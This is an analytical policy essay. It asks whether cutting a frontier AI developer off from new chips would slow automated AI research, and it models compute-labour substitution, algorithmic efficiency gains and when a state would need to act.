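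Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calculated from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, because AI systems can easily write more code than a task needs. Others at METR disagree with his estimate.

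These figures all describe people's productivity, but research also depends on chips. For a blocked developer, the important question is whether progress could keep accelerating on the chips it has. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems alone can make progress speed up, without more staff, compute or other outside inputs.

They test for it by multiplying three quantities:

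- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The gain from better AI.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Call it x.
- **The gain from better algorithms.** If algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, the index rises by roughly 6.5 points.

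Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15.

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points. If it rose fourfold, the gain was about 9% a point. Redwood Research's lower estimate implies only about 3%.

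This result depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a fourfold gain in productivity would pass it. But effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is increasing, so an average over the past 18 months may understate the current figure.

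Their fuller model adds a second source of acceleration, in which better AI brings in money that pays for more chips. A cut-off directly stops this, because the developer can no longer use its revenue to buy new chips. It doesn't directly stop AI from improving algorithms on the existing chips.

### Can research speed up on a fixed stock of chips?

Researchers disagree about this because they disagree about how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function:

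Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and Y is the pace of progress. α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), expresses the same thing as ρ. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve; above 1, they are substitutes.

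Suppose α is 0.5, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 10. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10⁻¹)⁻¹ = 1.8.

If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)² = 4.3.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
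| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

For small increases in labour, the choice of σ makes only a moderate difference. Across the values in the table, quadrupling labour would multiply the pace of progress by between 1.6 and 2.25, so even if Anthropic's employees were right about their own productivity, the company's progress might not have doubled. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would become anywhere from twice to hundreds of times as fast, depending on σ.

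Analysts at Epoch AI have argued that the elasticity of substitution is low. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and said that with so much complementarity, a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson made the opposite case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He doubts that estimates based on factories apply to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well. Over longer periods, companies also reorganise their work to make better use of whatever they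 have most of, and Davidson thinks AI systems could do this in days or weeks.

Davidson's best argument is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson answers that these large experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithms kept improving.

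He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a compute shortage would have little effect at first and might stop the acceleration later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He argues partly that a lower ρ would imply a maximum speed he finds implausibly low, a judgement based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

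Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If these companies could easily substitute compute for researchers, they should have moved strongly towards compute as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the first version of the model, they did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

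The second version counts large experiments instead of raw compute. It divides a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, so the same research chips support fewer experiments as training runs grow. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

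The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ if it stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ratio they used.

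The second version also implies, oddly, that a cut-off need not slow the developer's research into algorithms relative to a rival's. A blocked developer's training runs would stop growing along with its research compute, so it could run as many experiments at its own largest scale as before. The same would be true of a rival that tripled both its research compute and the size of its training runs. The developer would still fall behind, because it would have less compute for training its models.

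### AI researchers also need chips

The production function makes automated research look easier than it is, because it treats labour and compute as separate supplies. An AI researcher is a model running on chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, once an AI can fully replace a human researcher,

number of AI researchers = quality of algorithms × compute for running them ÷ compute each one needs.

Suppose a blocked developer uses 10% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 90% for experiments. It could run ten times as many AI researchers by using all of those chips, but that would leave none for experiments. To get ten times as many without reassigning chips, it would have to wait for better algorithms. If those cut the compute needed to run each AI researcher by two-thirds every year, the wait would be about 25 months. The developer could shorten the wait by moving chips from serving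 customers to research, but it could do this only once.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that research compute is already scarce. On 7 August the company moved its most capable model, Astra, into more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers gave other models enough extra chips to make up about 85% of the fall, which they would have had less reason to do if they already had all the compute they could use. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

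One of those bottlenecks is people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, of which AI can do a share a. If the tasks are complements, the speed-up has a limit even with unlimited effective compute:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ now describes how well one task can substitute for another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 26% of the tasks, research can go at most 1.8 times as fast. At 90% the limit is 100 times. The 26% is borrowed from Anthropic's index and is only an illustration, since humans still supervise that work. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

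As long as people are the main constraint, taking away chips slows research less than the production function suggests. As AI takes over more tasks, that constraint weakens rapidly and the supply of chips matters more. A cut-off would therefore slow research most in the later stages of automation, if the developer still needed large experiments by then.

### What a frozen stock still gains

Effective compute is computing capacity multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can do with one chip what used to take three. A developer cut off from new chips therefore still gains effective compute as long as its algorithms improve faster than its hardware fails.

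Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3 times for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Two estimates for the whole process of building a model are 3.5 and 10 times. Another study found a yearly gain in pretraining of 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. As a rough check, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 2.5 times a year.

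The next table compares a blocked developer that loses 9% of its hardware a year with a rival that triples its compute. Both have the same algorithms. The last two columns show how long each would take to reach ten times its initial effective compute.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Blocked developer's effective compute after 12 months | Rival's after 12 months | Months for the rival to reach 10 times | Months for the blocked developer |
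|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.4 | 4.5 | 18 | 89 |
| 2.5 times | 2.3 | 7.5 | 14 | 34 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 9.0 | 13 | 28 |
| 3.5 times | 3.2 | 10.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 times | 9.1 | 30.0 | 8 | 13 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the blocked developer has 2.7 times its original effective compute after a year, but only 30% as much as a rival that started with the same amount. That percentage is the same in every row because better algorithms help both developers equally.

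The estimates differ much more on how long a cut-off would delay the developer in absolute terms. If a state feared what the developer could do with ten times its present effective compute, the cut-off would delay the developer from reaching that level by between four months and nearly six years. At threefold improvement, the delay would be about 15 months.

The true delay is probably longer than the table suggests, for two reasons. Algorithms improved at these rates while companies were rapidly adding researchers and chips, so progress would probably be slower with a fixed stock of chips. Many improvements may also work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute, and capabilities eventually stagnate. They add that developers may have found algorithms suited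 to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A blocked developer would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that work well at smaller scale.

### Which would come first?

A cut-off halves a developer's hardware relative to its rivals' in about seven months if the rivals triple theirs each year. The developer can make up for this only if its algorithms improve faster than theirs. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, its research has to go about 2.1 times as fast as its rivals'. If they normally improve tenfold a year, 1.5 times as fast would be enough, because each month of research produces a larger improvement.

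If automated research speeds up every developer equally, the blocked one gains no advantage over the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI heavily in their research, so an advantage of this size would require one of them to automate much sooner or much better than its competitors. Rivals with three times as many chips could also run more AI researchers.

Suppose nevertheless that the blocked developer alone achieves a breakthrough in automated research, 12 or 24 months after the cut-off begins. The table shows how its effective compute would then change relative to that of its rivals, whose algorithms improve threefold a year.

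| Research speed compared with rivals' | Relative effective compute after another 12 months | Time to regain its original standing if the speed-up starts at month 12 | If it starts at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 1.5 times | Falls by about half | Never | Never |
| Medium: 3 times | Rises 2.7 times | 14 months | 29 months |
| Fast: 10 times | Rises about 6,000 times | Under 2 months | Just over 3 months |

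In the slow case, the cut-off works. The developer falls behind about half as fast as it would without the speed-up, and the state has time to negotiate, inspect or change its policy.

In the medium case, the answer depends on when the cut-off starts. A developer that has gone without chips for a year before the speed-up needs more than another year to recover, and rivals may automate their own research in that time. If the speed-up comes before the cut-off, the developer can keep increasing its lead after deliveries stop.

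The fast case is close to what Davidson has in mind, since growing 100,000-fold in a year would require slightly more than ten times the normal pace. Two years of blocked deliveries would then make almost no difference, because a three-month head start at that speed would give a 12-fold advantage in algorithms, slightly more than the 11-fold hardware disadvantage that builds up over those two years.

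Whether the fast case can happen on fixed hardware depends on σ, whose value is disputed. With α at 0.5, the production function allows a tenfold pace only if σ is above 0.77, and a threefold pace only if it is above 0.61. If the figure for manufacturing also holds for AI research, the medium case is possible but the fast one is not. The table also assumes that the developer can keep up its new speed for a year or more, which is unlikely if AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. They expect such growth spurts, especially in work that is easy to check.

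Rivals may also copy the improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows, in a model with several developers, that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even when it isn't within any single developer. A blocked developer could likewise benefit from other companies' published work.

### Why the state would have to act early

Suppose OpenAI meets its target of an automated AI researcher in March 2028. On the assumptions above, a cut-off starting in March 2027 would leave it with 30% of its original standing in hardware by that date, and one starting in September 2027 would leave it with 55%. If the state waited until the system was working, OpenAI would have both the automated researcher and all its chips. To be useful, a cut-off would have to start even earlier to allow for the time needed to obtain legal powers and for any hardware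 delivered to OpenAI but not yet installed.

A state that waits for clear proof that automated research is giving the developer an advantage will probably withhold chips too late. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, progress can become self-amplifying before anyone can see it accelerate. Progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying, so speed alone is a poor warning sign. Full automation (AL5) is a late sign too, because research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an argument in Anthropic's risk report for missing this possibility.

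Information available outside the companies is of limited use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

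Some better indicators are available in principle. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as capital's share of research spending, which would rise as developers spent more on computing and less on staff. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The rate at which algorithms become more efficient would be especially useful for judging a cut-off, because it largely determines how much more a developer can get from a fixed stock of chips.

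A government that acted on early signs would often be acting against a developer that was not about to accelerate. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8%. Those forecasts predate the rise in Anthropic's index, and they allow for new hardware. At odds like these, a government unwilling to risk a false alarm will tend to wait, which leaves less time for the shortage to take effect.

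Anthropic has agreed to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to track their progress publicly. Both companies currently publish their figures by choice. A developer that expected those figures to trigger a cut-off would have good reason to stop publishing them, so the state would need inspectors or a reporting law in place before it threatened to withhold chips.
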